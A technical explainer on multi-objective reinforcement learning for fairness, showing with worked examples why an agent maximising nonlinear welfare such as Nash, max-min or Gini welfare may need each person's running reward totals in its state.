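# Adding each person's accumulated reward to the agent's state so that it can learn nonlinear welfare objectives

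## Why the agent may need to remember what each person has received

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as it can. Many systems that people would like to build this way serve more than one person. A delivery fleet has customers in every district, for example, and a vaccine programme supplies many countries. The agent can then receive a separate reward for each person, and its designer must decide how to combine those rewards into one goal. If the goal is their sum, the agent may maximise it by giving one person nearly everything. Fairer goals are nonlinear, and under a nonlinear goal the best action can depend on what each person has already received. One remedy is to show the agent a running total of each person's rewards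 when it chooses an action.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. Deliveries go up, but some locations get worse service than before because the agent earns more from clusters of customers that are easy to reach. The engineers raise the reward for the neglected locations, but changing the weights in a sum of rewards only shifts the poor service to other locations.

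### Why ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore the past

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each such step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. An episode is one complete run of T steps, where T is called the horizon, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often multiply the reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less; γ = 1 means no discounting. The value of a policy in a state is the average return the policy collects from that state onward.

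In a multi-objective MDP, the reward is a vector of n numbers. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) treats these numbers as objectives in general, such as travel time and fuel cost. Here each number is one person's reward, so an episode ends with n returns, one for each person.

An agent that maximises the expected sum of a single reward does not need to remember how much it has collected, because past reward adds the same amount to every option. Suppose it has collected 50 so far and must choose between an option worth 7 more on average and one worth 5 more. The expected totals are 57 and 55. Had it collected only 3, they would be 10 and 8, and the first option would still be better by 2. The Bellman equation, on which most solution methods rest, relies on this property. It defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus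 the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what may happen, with no term for past reward. Roijers and colleagues stress that the equation assumes additive returns. They also restate a classical theorem that, with an infinite horizon and additive returns, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and never randomises. With a fixed horizon, the agent may also need to know how many steps remain, but it still does not need to know what it has earned.

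If the goal is a weighted sum of each person's total reward, the agent doesn't need to remember what each person has received. Let R be the vector of past rewards, G the vector of rewards to come, and w the vector of weights. Then w·(R + G) = w·R + w·G, and w·R is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best. The designer can turn each reward vector into one number as it arrives and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

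### Three measures of how everyone fares

Fan and colleagues compare an outcome that gives two people 10 and 0 with one that gives them 4 each. The first is better by the plain sum, 10 against 8. Anyone who thinks the second is better needs a different welfare function, W, a rule that turns the n people's returns into the one number the agent should maximise. Work on fair reinforcement learning often uses three such functions.

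Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the n returns, or the nth root of their product. It requires nonnegative returns, and it is zero if any person's return is zero. Some papers leave out the root. This doesn't change the ranking of outcomes that are certain, but it can change the ranking when outcomes are random and the agent must compare averages. Max-min welfare, also called egalitarian welfare, is the return of the worst-off person.

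Generalized Gini welfare sorts people's returns from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use positive weights that sum to 1 and strictly decrease, so the worst-off person counts most. The measure approaches max-min welfare as the first weight approaches 1, and the plain average as the weights approach equality.

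| Measure | (10, 0) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 8 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 4 |
| Max-min welfare | 0 | 4 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 3 | 4 |

The last row depends on the weights. If the worse-off person has weight w, then (10, 0) scores 10(1 − w) while (4, 4) always scores 4, so the even split scores higher only when w is above 0.6. Siddique and colleagues use weights of 5/9 and 4/9 in one example, and with those (10, 0) would score higher, at about 4.4.

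Under the transfer principle, or Pigou-Dalton principle, welfare should rise whenever a better-off person gives a worse-off person some amount smaller than the gap between them. A transfer of 5 turns (10, 0) into (5, 5), and every set of strictly decreasing Gini weights ranks (5, 5) higher. Moving from (10, 0) to (4, 4) also loses 2 units, and the principle doesn't determine how much loss is acceptable for more equality, so the Gini ranking above depends on the weights. Welfare defined as the minimum alone satisfies the principle only weakly, because a transfer between two people who are both better off than the worst-off person leaves it unchanged. Fan and colleagues' version of egalitarian welfare breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person in each outcome.

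### When past reward changes the ranking

With a nonlinear W, the best policy can depend on past rewards, because W(R + G) is not W(R) + W(G), where R is the reward already received and G is the reward still to come. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example with Nash welfare. From some state, the agent can follow a policy that yields future rewards of (1, 1) or one that yields (10, 0). If only future rewards count, the first policy has a Nash welfare of 1 and the second has 0. But if the two people have already received (0, 10), the second policy is better. It brings their totals to (10, 10), with a Nash welfare of 10, while the first brings them to (1, 11), with a Nash welfare of about 3.3.

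*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same reversal with Gini weights, using an example with one last unit of reward to give out. If the totals are (10, 2), giving the unit to the second person scores higher than giving it to the first, by the larger weight minus the smaller one. If the totals are (2, 10), giving it to the first person scores higher by the same margin. The environment's state and the available actions are identical in both cases.

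Applying W to each reward vector as it arrives and adding up the results would restore an ordinary problem, but it does not work for sharing things out over time. If W is the minimum, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0, so an agent scored this way at each step would have no reason to take turns. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) treats scoring each step as a legitimate goal where an immediate combination of rewards matters in itself, for instance where some combination is dangerous at the moment it occurs.

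### A two-round example

Vamplew and Foale (2026) give a two-round example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. In round one, the reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Both outcomes lead to the same state. In round two, the agent gives a reward to either the first person, (4, 0), or the second, (0, 4), and the episode ends. Welfare is the minimum of the two people's returns, computed for each episode and then averaged over episodes.

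An agent that sees the running totals pays whoever missed out in round one. Every episode ends at (4, 4), with a minimum of 4. (The action labels in Vamplew and Foale's rule for round two do not match the payoffs they list, but their result of 4 in every episode leaves no doubt about which choices they mean.)

Without the totals, the agent sees the same state in every second round, so it can only reward the second person with some fixed probability p. It therefore makes the right choice with probability p in the half of episodes that began with (4, 0), and with probability 1 − p in the other half. A right choice is worth 4 and a wrong one 0, so the average is ½·4p + ½·4(1 − p) = 2 for any p. Better training cannot raise this average, because the agent lacks the information it needs to tell the two cases apart.

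Each episode distributes 8 units in all, so an agent that maximised the plain sum would have no reason to prefer one split over another. Nash welfare gives the same scores as the minimum, 4 for the agent with totals and 2 for the agent without them. Under Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the agent without totals loses less, averaging 3.2, because a lopsided (8, 0) split still scores 2.4.

Roijers and colleagues made this point earlier with a less symmetrical example. Their agent reaches a state with past rewards of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), where it can choose (4, 4) or (0, 5). After (3, 3), the best choice is (4, 4), which brings the smaller total to 7. After (5, 0), the best choice is (0, 5), even though its own minimum is zero, because it brings the smaller total to 5, while (4, 4) would bring it only to 4.

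### The same trap with n people

Fan and colleagues show that the loss can exceed half the achievable welfare and grow with the number of people. In their example, one of n people, chosen uniformly at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state whoever was chosen. Each of its n actions there leaves out a different person and gives everyone else a reward of 1.

If the agent knows each person's total, it leaves out the person who has already been paid. Everyone finishes with 1, and Nash welfare is 1. Under a state-only policy, which picks an action (possibly at random) from the environment's current state alone, the agent has to guess whom to leave out. A wrong guess leaves one person with 2 and another with 0, so the product is 0. Suppose the policy leaves out person i with probability pᵢ. The chance of a right guess is the sum of pᵢ/n over all n people, which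 is 1/n because the pᵢ sum to 1. Expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n for every state-only policy.

The size of the loss depends on the welfare function. Max-min welfare also falls to 1/n. Under Gini weights, a wrong guess lowers welfare by only the difference between the largest and smallest weights, which can be small when the weights are spread over many people. Welfare falls towards zero under measures in which one person's zero cancels everyone else's gains.

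### When the agent can do without the totals

Memory adds nothing if the totals are always the same whenever the agent reaches a given state. Vamplew and Foale mention as exceptions environments that give no reward until the last step and fully deterministic environments. But even in a deterministic environment, the agent may need to know more than its current state, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. A taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. A ride in A gives a reward of (1, 0), a ride in B gives (0, 1), and driving between them takes a step and gives no reward. The best plan for Nash welfare is one ride in A, the drive, then one ride in B, so the taxi is in A at two different moments and has to do something different each time. A state-only policy that never randomises ends with a Nash welfare of 0, and one that does randomise completes the plan at most a quarter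 of the time. The taxi could follow a fixed schedule if it tracked time instead of the totals. Tracking time does not help in the two-round example, because chance decides who receives the reward in round one.

People already keep this kind of memory outside toy problems. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remembering to Be Fair* that COVAX, the international programme that allocated COVID vaccines, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and that its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input. They also point out that end-of-episode totals don't capture when each country receives its doses. For example, one plan might deliver 40,000 doses to country A over two months and then 40,000 to country B over the next two, while another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. The final totals are equal, but B may well object to the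 first plan. A welfare function that depends only on the returns cannot distinguish the two plans unless discounting makes their returns differ.

### Putting the totals in the state

The solution is to include the running totals, R, in the agent's state. The augmented state, a term that Vamplew and Foale credit to a 2006 paper by Geibel, combines the environment's state with R, and with the time step where that matters. After each action the agent adds the new reward vector to R, and when the episode ends it receives the single number W(R) as its only reward. The state now contains everything in the past that affects welfare, so this is an ordinary MDP with one additive reward, and the standard theory applies. In the two-round example, the second-round state becomes two states, with totals (4, 0) and (0, 4), and each has its own best action. In Fan and colleagues' example, the final state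 becomes n states. Longer episodes can produce far more combinations of totals, and Roijers and colleagues warn that the larger state space can itself make the problem intractable.

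## Choosing the objective: expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns

The agent's need for running totals depends on whether its designer averages over episodes before or after applying the welfare function W. The designer has to average to give a policy one score, because the policy's returns can vary between episodes when the environment, the policy, or both are random.

Let G be the vector of each person's return from one episode, and let E mean the average over episodes. Expected welfare, E[W(G)], is the average of the welfare computed for each episode. The welfare of expected returns, W(E[G]), is the welfare computed once from each person's average return. Researchers call the first the expected scalarised return (ESR) and the second the scalarised expected return (SER). The two are equal if W is a weighted sum, but they can differ if W is nonlinear and returns vary between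 episodes.

Nash welfare, max-min welfare and Gini welfare are all concave, meaning that the welfare of a blend of two outcomes is at least as high as the same blend of their separate welfares. For any concave W, Jensen's inequality then gives E[W(G)] ≤ W(E[G]). For example, Siddique and colleagues noted in 2020 that Gini welfare equals the smallest weighted sum that can be obtained by assigning the weights to people in any order. Under expected welfare, the order that gives the smallest sum can differ between episodes. The welfare of expected returns uses a single order for all episodes, so it cannot be lower than expected welfare.

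Fan and colleagues use two policies to show that the objectives can favor different choices. The first policy gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The second always gives (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. The first policy's expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), with a Nash welfare of 0.5, so it scores higher on the welfare of expected returns. But in every episode one of the two people gets nothing, so its expected Nash welfare is 0, and the second policy scores higher on expected welfare.

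### When a state-only policy is enough

For the welfare of expected returns, the agent usually doesn't need running totals. Siddique and colleagues (2020, Lemma 3.1) proved that there is always an optimal state-only policy for this objective if policies may randomise. They state the result for infinite-horizon problems and note that it holds for any W that increases with people's returns, not just Gini welfare.

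With discounting, the proof uses expected visit counts. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit after t steps is weighted by γᵗ. Person i's expected return is the sum of d(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, where rᵢ is that person's reward. Two policies with the same visit counts therefore have the same expected returns and the same W(E[G]).

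Now take any policy, however much history it uses, and build a state-only copy. In state s, the copy picks action a with probability d(s, a) divided by the total count for s. The copy has the same visit counts as the original, because both sets of counts satisfy the same equations:

d(s′) = μ(s′) + γ · Σ d(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here d(s′) is the total count for state s′, μ(s′) is the probability of starting there, P is the probability of moving there from s after action a, and the sum runs over all s and a. When γ is below 1, these equations have only one solution for given action probabilities. The copy therefore gives every person the same expected return as the original.

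In the two-round example, the agent with running totals pays whoever missed out in round one, so in round two it pays each person half the time. Its state-only copy tosses a fair coin in round two. Both policies have expected returns of (4, 4), whose minimum is 4. But the copy's episodes end at (4, 4) only half the time, and at (8, 0) and (0, 8) a quarter of the time each. The copy pays each person in round two as often as the original agent does, but its choice doesn't depend on who was paid in round one. This changes expected welfare but not expected returns.

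The n-person example shows a wider gap. If the agent leaves out a person chosen at random, each person's expected return is 1 and the welfare of expected returns is 1, but expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

With a fixed horizon, the same argument applies separately at each time step, so the agent may need to see the step number, but it still doesn't need to see each person's accumulated reward.

Siddique and colleagues also state the lemma for the long-run average reward per step, but it does not hold there as stated. Suppose the agent starts in place A and can move between A and B. Each step spent staying in A gives a reward of (1, 0), each step spent staying in B gives (0, 1), and moving gives no reward. If the agent alternates between the two places and stays longer each time, the share of steps it spends moving goes to zero, so its long-run average is (0.5, 0.5). A state-only policy that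 leaves both places with fixed positive probabilities keeps losing reward to moves, and one that never leaves A gets (1, 0). State-only policies can get arbitrarily close to (0.5, 0.5), but none reaches it.

### When the agent may not randomise

The lemma assumes that the agent can randomize, which is sometimes not allowed. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate. If the policy must be deterministic, conditioning it on history can improve it even when the objective is the welfare of expected returns.

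They show this with an example adapted from White (1982). There is one state, and the agent can choose (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at every step, forever. A deterministic state-only policy must repeat the same action, so only (1, 1) gives both people anything, with returns of 1/(1 − γ) each. An agent that alternates between the first two actions gets 3/(1 − γ²) for the first person and 3γ/(1 − γ²) for the second. Both are higher than 1/(1 − γ) when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, repeating (1, 1) gives (10, 10), while alternating gives about (15.8, 14.2).

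An agent that alternates only needs to know whose turn it is, and one that randomises doesn't need even that. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, its expected returns are (15, 15), which is slightly better than alternating, whether measured by the minimum or by Nash welfare. The expected returns are also (15, 15) if the agent tosses the coin once at the start and repeats the winning action forever, a kind of policy that Roijers and colleagues call a mixture policy. The two policies therefore have the same welfare of expected returns, even though every episode under the mixture policy ends at (30, 0) or (0, 30).

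In the two-round example, running totals let a deterministic agent raise the minimum expected return from 2 to 4. Without them, the agent must always reward the same person in round two, so the expected returns are (6, 2) or (2, 6).

Roijers and colleagues go further and claim that reward history can help under the welfare of expected returns even when the agent may randomise, but their example does not support this. In the example, the agent has past rewards of (5, 0) or (3, 3) and then chooses (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the two pasts are equally likely, an agent that uses the history ends with (5, 5) or (7, 7), an average of (6, 6). An agent that ignores the history and tosses a fair coin between the two actions also averages (6, 6). The history does help if the score is expected welfare. It also helps if the agent must be deterministic, because its best average without the history is then (8,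 5.5).

### Fair in every episode or fair on average

Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare because they did not want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every episode and its outcomes even out only across many. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) argue for the same choice in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*. In their example, a fleet of agents delivers limited goods to several types of household, and they want each type to receive the same share every time the fleet goes out.

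In one of their examples, two agents each choose between two actions. One pair of choices gives (5, 5), and two other pairs give (11, 0) and (0, 11). If the agents pick one of the last two at random, expected returns are (5.5, 5.5), which scores higher than (5, 5) on the welfare of expected returns even though someone always gets nothing. The environment is deterministic, so the inequality comes from the agents' own randomising.

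A 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues, a different team with the same first author as the 2020 paper, takes the opposite position. They argue that maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness and only maximising the welfare of expected returns can. The only reason they give is that W is nonlinear, which explains why the two objectives differ but not which is fairer.

Siddique and colleagues' method also relies on expected welfare, the objective they reject. It starts from a policy trained only to maximise total reward and leaves that policy's parameters unchanged. A separate network, the critic, scores each available action, and the method makes high-scoring actions more likely. The critic is trained on the increase in welfare at each step, W(R + r) − W(R), where R is the running totals and r is the new reward vector. Over an episode these increases add up to W of the final totals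 minus W of zero, so the average sum across episodes is expected welfare minus a constant. Siddique and colleagues describe maximising this as equivalent to maximising the welfare of expected returns, but in general it is not. In Fan and colleagues' choice, with Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the summed increases would average 0.3 for the lottery and 0.5 − ε for the sure option, while the welfare of expected returns favours the lottery. In one experiment, Siddique and colleagues nevertheless evaluate the adjusted policy on the welfare of expected returns, by applying W to the average returns from 100 test episodes.

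One better argument for the welfare of expected returns is that people may face the system many times. If ε is 0.4 in Fan and colleagues' choice, the sure option gives each person only 0.1. Expected Nash welfare is still higher for the sure option (0.1) than for the lottery (0). But if the same two people face this choice 1,000 times, the lottery gives each of them about 500 and the sure option gives each of them 100, so both would prefer the lottery.

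Chouaki and colleagues concede a related point, which to my mind is the most serious objection to expected Nash welfare.

 

Suppose, with numbers that fit their example, that one option gives (10, 10) for certain and the other gives (0, 20) or (20, 2) with equal probability. The second option averages (10, 11), which is better for the second person and no worse for the first. Yet expected Nash welfare is higher for the first option, at 10 compared with about 3.2. Maximising it can therefore mean choosing an option that is worse for someone on average and better for no one. Chouaki and colleagues reply that averages are the wrong test and propose first-order stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions. For one person, an option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of return. The second option does not dominate the first for the second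 person, who is certain to get 10 under the first option but has only an even chance of reaching 10 under the second.

Expected welfare also handles indivisible goods poorly. Suppose the agent must give a single item to one of two people, and does so only once. Giving it to the first person and tossing a coin for it both have an expected Nash welfare of 0, and under Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3 both score 0.3. Most people would think the coin toss fairer, but only the welfare of expected returns ranks it higher.

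The case for expected welfare is strongest when each person faces the system only once. If each episode serves different households or patients, nobody experiences the average over episodes, and someone who receives nothing doesn't benefit when a person in the same position does well in another episode. When the agent has one item to give out, an equal chance beforehand may be the best it can offer, but in the two-round example it can give both people an equal outcome without losing any reward.

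With the running totals in the state, expected welfare also ensures that a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal in every augmented state it can lead to. Siddique and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that, under the welfare of expected discounted returns, the best policy from the starting state may no longer be best from a state the agent reaches later. They relate this to dynamic inconsistency in decision theory.

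Much of the disagreement depends on where an episode begins and ends. Fan and colleagues mention an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts and should consider who got their favourite in previous weeks. If each week is an episode, one dessert a week can never be fair. If a year is one episode, the assistant can take turns, and expected welfare rewards this. Similarly, a designer who treats the 1,000 repeated choices as one long episode no longer has to prefer 0.1 each time, because an agent that takes turns gives each person 500. So when the same people keep coming back, the designer can either carry their totals over between encounters or accept fairness on average. If each encounter involves different people, only expected welfare measures how evenly each group fared.

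### Nash welfare and its logarithm

A designer who chooses expected welfare must also choose the exact form of W. The logarithm of Nash welfare is the average of the logarithms of people's returns, and many papers maximise the sum of these logarithms instead of Nash welfare itself because products of many numbers are awkward to compute. Fan and colleagues do this in their experiments and describe it as equivalent. Because the logarithm preserves order, the two objectives are equivalent when outcomes are certain and for the welfare of expected returns, where W applies to a single vector of averages, but they differ under expected welfare.

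Suppose the agent can choose between an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9) and a sure outcome.

| Form of W | Even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9) | Sure (4, 4) | Sure (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 2.77 | 3.58 |
| Product without the root | 41 | 16 | 36 |

The gamble has higher expected Nash welfare than a sure (4, 4) but a lower expected sum of logarithms. Compared with a sure (6, 6), it is lower on both measures but has a higher expected product. The two people have equal returns in all these outcomes, so the objectives disagree about risk rather than fairness between them. When everyone gets the same amount x, Nash welfare is x, so only the average matters. The logarithm penalises variation from one episode to the next, and the product rewards it.

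### Zero and negative returns

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a policy that leaves anyone with nothing, however rarely, has an expected sum of logarithms of minus infinity. In the two-round example, every policy without running totals gets this score, so the agent can't distinguish a policy that often leaves someone with nothing from one that seldom does. Expected Nash welfare avoids this problem because an episode in which someone gets nothing counts as 0.

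To avoid infinities, Fan and colleagues add a positive smoothing constant λ to each return and maximise the expected sum of ln(Rᵢ + λ), where Rᵢ is person i's total. The choice of λ can change which policy is best, because a smaller λ penalises leaving someone with nothing more heavily. For example, suppose one policy gives two people either (10, 10) or (10, 0) with equal probability, and another always gives them (1, 1). The second policy scores close to 0 for any small λ. The first has an expected score of about 1.15 at λ = 0.01, which makes it the better policy, but about −1.15 at λ = 0.0001, which makes it the worse one.

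A large constant has the opposite effect. With λ above 8, (10, 0) scores higher than (4, 4), because (10 + λ)·λ is then larger than (4 + λ)². The objective no longer protects the person with nothing, and that protection was the reason for using Nash welfare.

Smoothing also makes the best policy depend on the units of reward. Fan and colleagues count it as an advantage of Nash welfare that multiplying one person's rewards by a constant does not change the best policy. With smoothing and λ = 1, (4, 4) beats (10, 0). If the same rewards are measured in units ten times as large, they become (0.4, 0.4) and (1, 0), and the second wins, with (1 + 1)(0 + 1) = 2 against (0.4 + 1)² = 1.96. A designer who uses smoothing must therefore choose λ relative to the size of typical returns, and should check the finished policy on unsmoothed Nash welfare.

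Negative returns are a harder problem for Nash welfare. With two people, returns of (−3, −3) have a product of 9, the same as (3, 3). Fan and colleagues treat Nash welfare as undefined or minus infinity in such cases and consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are all nonnegative. Adding a constant to make everyone's return positive has the same drawback as smoothing, since the size of the constant can change the ranking.

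Max-min and Gini welfare work with negative returns without adjustment. Adding a constant to everyone's return raises max-min welfare by that constant, and Gini welfare too if its weights sum to 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Both therefore suit problems with negative rewards, such as the traffic-light experiments in Siddique and colleagues' 2020 paper, where each reward is minus the waiting time on one of the roads into a junction.

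## Building the augmented problem

After choosing expected welfare and an exact form of W, the designer turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with a single reward. Geibel's 2006 paper *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* did this for agents with a limit on some cost, such as a robot that collects items and must not run out of energy. Geibel added the cost so far to the state and called the result an "augmented state space". He deserves credit more for the term than for the idea, since he described including a battery's status in the state as "RL folklore".

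The same trick works whenever rewards depend on history. *Rewarding Behaviors* explains that the designer adds variables to the state that track the relevant part of the history, so that the usual solution methods apply again. Finding a small set of such variables can take ingenuity, but here one running total per person is enough because W depends only on the n returns. If the goal also depended on when each person received their rewards, as in the vaccine example, the state would need more variables.

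### The state and how it changes

An augmented state is a triple (s, R, t), where s is the environment's state, R is the vector of running totals, and t is the number of steps left. With a horizon of T, the agent has taken k = T − t steps. Every episode starts with R = 0 and t = T.

When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward vector r and the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability. The new augmented state is

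(s′, R + γᵏ · r, t − 1)

The factor γᵏ discounts each reward as it comes in, so that R equals the vector of returns when the episode ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rewards over three steps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). After each step, R is (1, 0), (1, 0.9) and finally (1.81, 0.9). At t = 0 the agent receives W(R), its only reward for the episode. The designer should not discount this reward again, because R already includes the discount.

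Discounting can produce very many different totals even when every reward is a whole number, so methods that store a value for each augmented state usually round R. Geibel did this with his costs. On small, randomly generated problems, the augmented state gave the worst results of the four methods he compared. He attributed this to the much larger state space and the rounding errors.

### Solving backwards from the end

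Peng and colleagues give a recursion for the best achievable expected welfare, V, from any augmented state:

V(s, R, 0) = W(R)

V(s, R, t) = max over a of E[V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) · r, t − 1)]

The first line covers the end of the episode, when the totals are final. The second covers every earlier step. It averages the value of the next augmented state over the possible outcomes of each action, then takes the highest average. The immediate reward enters through R, rather than being added to the value of the next state as in the ordinary Bellman equation, and W is applied only once, at the end.

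Peng and colleagues prove by induction on t that no policy can do better than V, even one that remembers every past state and action. With no steps left, the agent has no choices to make and welfare is W(R), so the claim holds.

Suppose the claim holds with t − 1 steps left, and an agent with t steps left takes an action a that leads to state s′ with new totals R′. By assumption, the most it can achieve from there is V(s′, R′, t − 1), which depends on the past only through R′. The agent sees which s′ it has reached before it acts again, so it can follow the best continuation in each case. The most it can get from a is therefore the average of these values over the possible next states. If it randomises between actions, its score is a weighted average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best of them. The agent should therefore take the best action, which gives it a score of exactly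 V(s, R, t) and completes the proof.

An agent that sees s, R and t therefore never needs to randomise to maximise expected welfare. The same argument fails for the welfare of expected returns, because that score is not an average over the possible next states. The best continuation from one next state can depend on what the agent would do in the others.

Peng and colleagues assume that the state and action determine the reward vector, so only the next state is random. If the reward is random too, the average in the second line must run over both rewards and next states. The proof still works if the agent sees each reward it receives. But Peng and colleagues point out that replacing a random reward with its average is not safe unless W is a weighted sum.

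### The two-round example with a safe option

Vamplew and Foale extend their two-round example by giving the agent a choice in round one between a gamble and a safe option. The gamble yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent can then give 4 to either person, as before. After the safe option, the episode always ends with returns of (3, 3). Welfare is again the minimum of the two returns, and there is no discounting.

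The recursion starts with the last decision and works back to the first.

| Steps left | Situation | Best choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gambled, totals (4, 0) | Pay the second person, ending at (4, 4) | 4 |
| 1 | Gambled, totals (0, 4) | Pay the first person, ending at (4, 4) | 4 |
| 1 | Took the safe option | End at (3, 3) | 3 |
| 2 | Start, totals (0, 0) | Gamble | 4 |

In the last row, the gamble is worth ½·4 + ½·4 = 4 and the safe option is worth 3, so the agent gambles and then evens out people's rewards.

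A state-only policy does best by refusing the gamble. As in the original example, gambling gives it an expected welfare of only 2. If it gambles with probability q, its expected welfare is 2q + 3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0, where it equals 3. So the totals also affect the choice in round one, even though they are still (0, 0) then, because the gamble is worth taking only if the agent will later know how it turned out.

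Nash welfare gives the same numbers. But under Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the gamble is worth 3.2 even without the totals, so the state-only policy would also gamble.

The example also shows how using average rewards can lead to the wrong choice. The gamble's average reward in round one is (2, 2). If the designer used this average in the recursion instead of the two actual outcomes, the episode would appear to end at (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a minimum of 2. The resulting policy would choose the safe option and lose 1 unit of welfare.

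### Paying for welfare as it changes

A single payment at the end of a long episode gives the agent little guidance about which of its actions helped. The designer can instead pay it after every step for the change in welfare, the same signal that Siddique and colleagues used to train their critic in 2026:

payment = W(R_new) − W(R_old)

Over an episode, each intermediate value of W appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Writing R₀ for the totals at the start and R_T for the totals at the end,

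[W(R₁) − W(R₀)] + [W(R₂) − W(R₁)] + … + [W(R_T) − W(R_{T−1})] = W(R_T) − W(R₀)

W(R₀) is the same for every policy, so subtracting it does not change which policy is best. For Nash, max-min and Gini welfare, W(R₀) is zero. If the agent is rewarded only at the end of an episode, an augmented state is worth V(s, R, t). If it is rewarded at every step, the state is worth V(s, R, t) − W(R), because the agent has already collected the rest. W(R) does not depend on what the agent does next, so the ranking of actions in the middle of an episode also stays the same.

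Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) use these rewards in *AETDICE* to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their version gives the full W(r) at the first step, so the rewards sum to exactly W(R_T) for any W(0). They argue that more frequent rewards suit learning from samples, and that existing methods for recorded data need only minor changes to handle expected welfare.

The choice of W determines how much more frequent the signal is. With five people and max-min or Nash welfare, the signal is zero until all five have received something. Gini welfare with positive weights gives a signal for every gain. In the two-round example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a first reward of (4, 0) gives a signal of 1.2. Giving the next 4 units to the second person adds 2.8, while giving them to the first person adds only 1.2. Under max-min welfare, the fair sequence gives signals of 0 and then 4, so the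 agent gets useful feedback no earlier than it would from a single signal at the end.

The designer must smooth the sum of logarithms before rewarding the agent step by step, because the difference between two values of minus infinity is undefined. With a small smoothing constant λ, the rewards are finite but very uneven. At λ = 0.01, raising one person's total from 0 to 1 gives the agent a reward of about 4.6, while raising it from 1 to 2 gives about 0.7.

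Many learning programs discount later rewards by default. Discounting these payments would change the objective, because the intermediate values of W would no longer cancel. Suppose one plan raises welfare by 3 at the first step and another raises it by 4 at the eleventh. The second plan ends with higher welfare, but an extra discount factor of 0.9 per step would reduce its payment to about 1.4, so the agent would prefer the first plan. The designer should discount the rewards inside R but not the payments.

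The agent also cannot choose actions by their immediate reward alone. If the safe option in the extended example gave its (3, 3) in round one, the agent would immediately receive 3 for choosing it and 0 for choosing the gamble, but the gamble would still be worth more over the whole episode.

### When the agent needs to know the time

With a fixed horizon, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, even when the environment's state and each person's total are the same. Suppose the agent has two steps left and nobody has received anything. It can settle, which gives two people (1, 1) and ends the episode. It can also wait, which gives nothing but has an even chance of leading to a state where the next step gives (3, 3). If waiting fails, the agent is back where it started with one step left.

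With one step left, the agent should settle, since waiting would bring nothing. With two steps left, it should wait, because waiting gives an expected welfare of ½·3 + ½·1 = 2 and settling gives 1. An agent that sees s and R but not t faces the same (s, R) both times. If it settles with probability q each time, its expected welfare is 1.5 − 0.5q², which is highest, at 1.5, when it always waits. These numbers are the same for Nash, max-min and Gini welfare because the two people always have equal returns.

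Discounting is another reason to track time. A reward r after k steps adds γᵏ · r to the totals, so the same reward changes them less if it comes later. Suppose γ is 0.5, the totals are (1, 0), and the agent must choose between final rewards of (0, 1) and (3, 0.5). If it has taken one step, the final totals are (1, 0.5) or (2.5, 0.25), and the second has higher Nash welfare (0.79 against 0.71). If it has taken two steps, they are (1, 0.25) or (1.75, 0.125), and the first has higher Nash welfare (0.50 against 0.47).

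The state doesn't need to include the time step if there is no discounting and the episode ends when the agent reaches a certain state, rather than after a set number of steps. What can happen from (s, R) is then the same no matter when the agent gets there. Geibel likewise left time out of the state when γ = 1 and included it when γ was below 1.

### An exception with an infinite horizon

If the horizon is infinite, the number of steps left never changes, so the agent needs to track time only because of discounting. For Nash, max-min and Gini welfare, it can rescale the accumulated rewards instead of tracking time.

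These three measures scale with their inputs. Multiplying everyone's return by a positive number c multiplies welfare by c, so W(cx) = c · W(x). Let G be the vector of future rewards, discounted back to the present step only. The final returns are R + γᵏG, and

W(R + γᵏG) = γᵏ · W(R/γᵏ + G)

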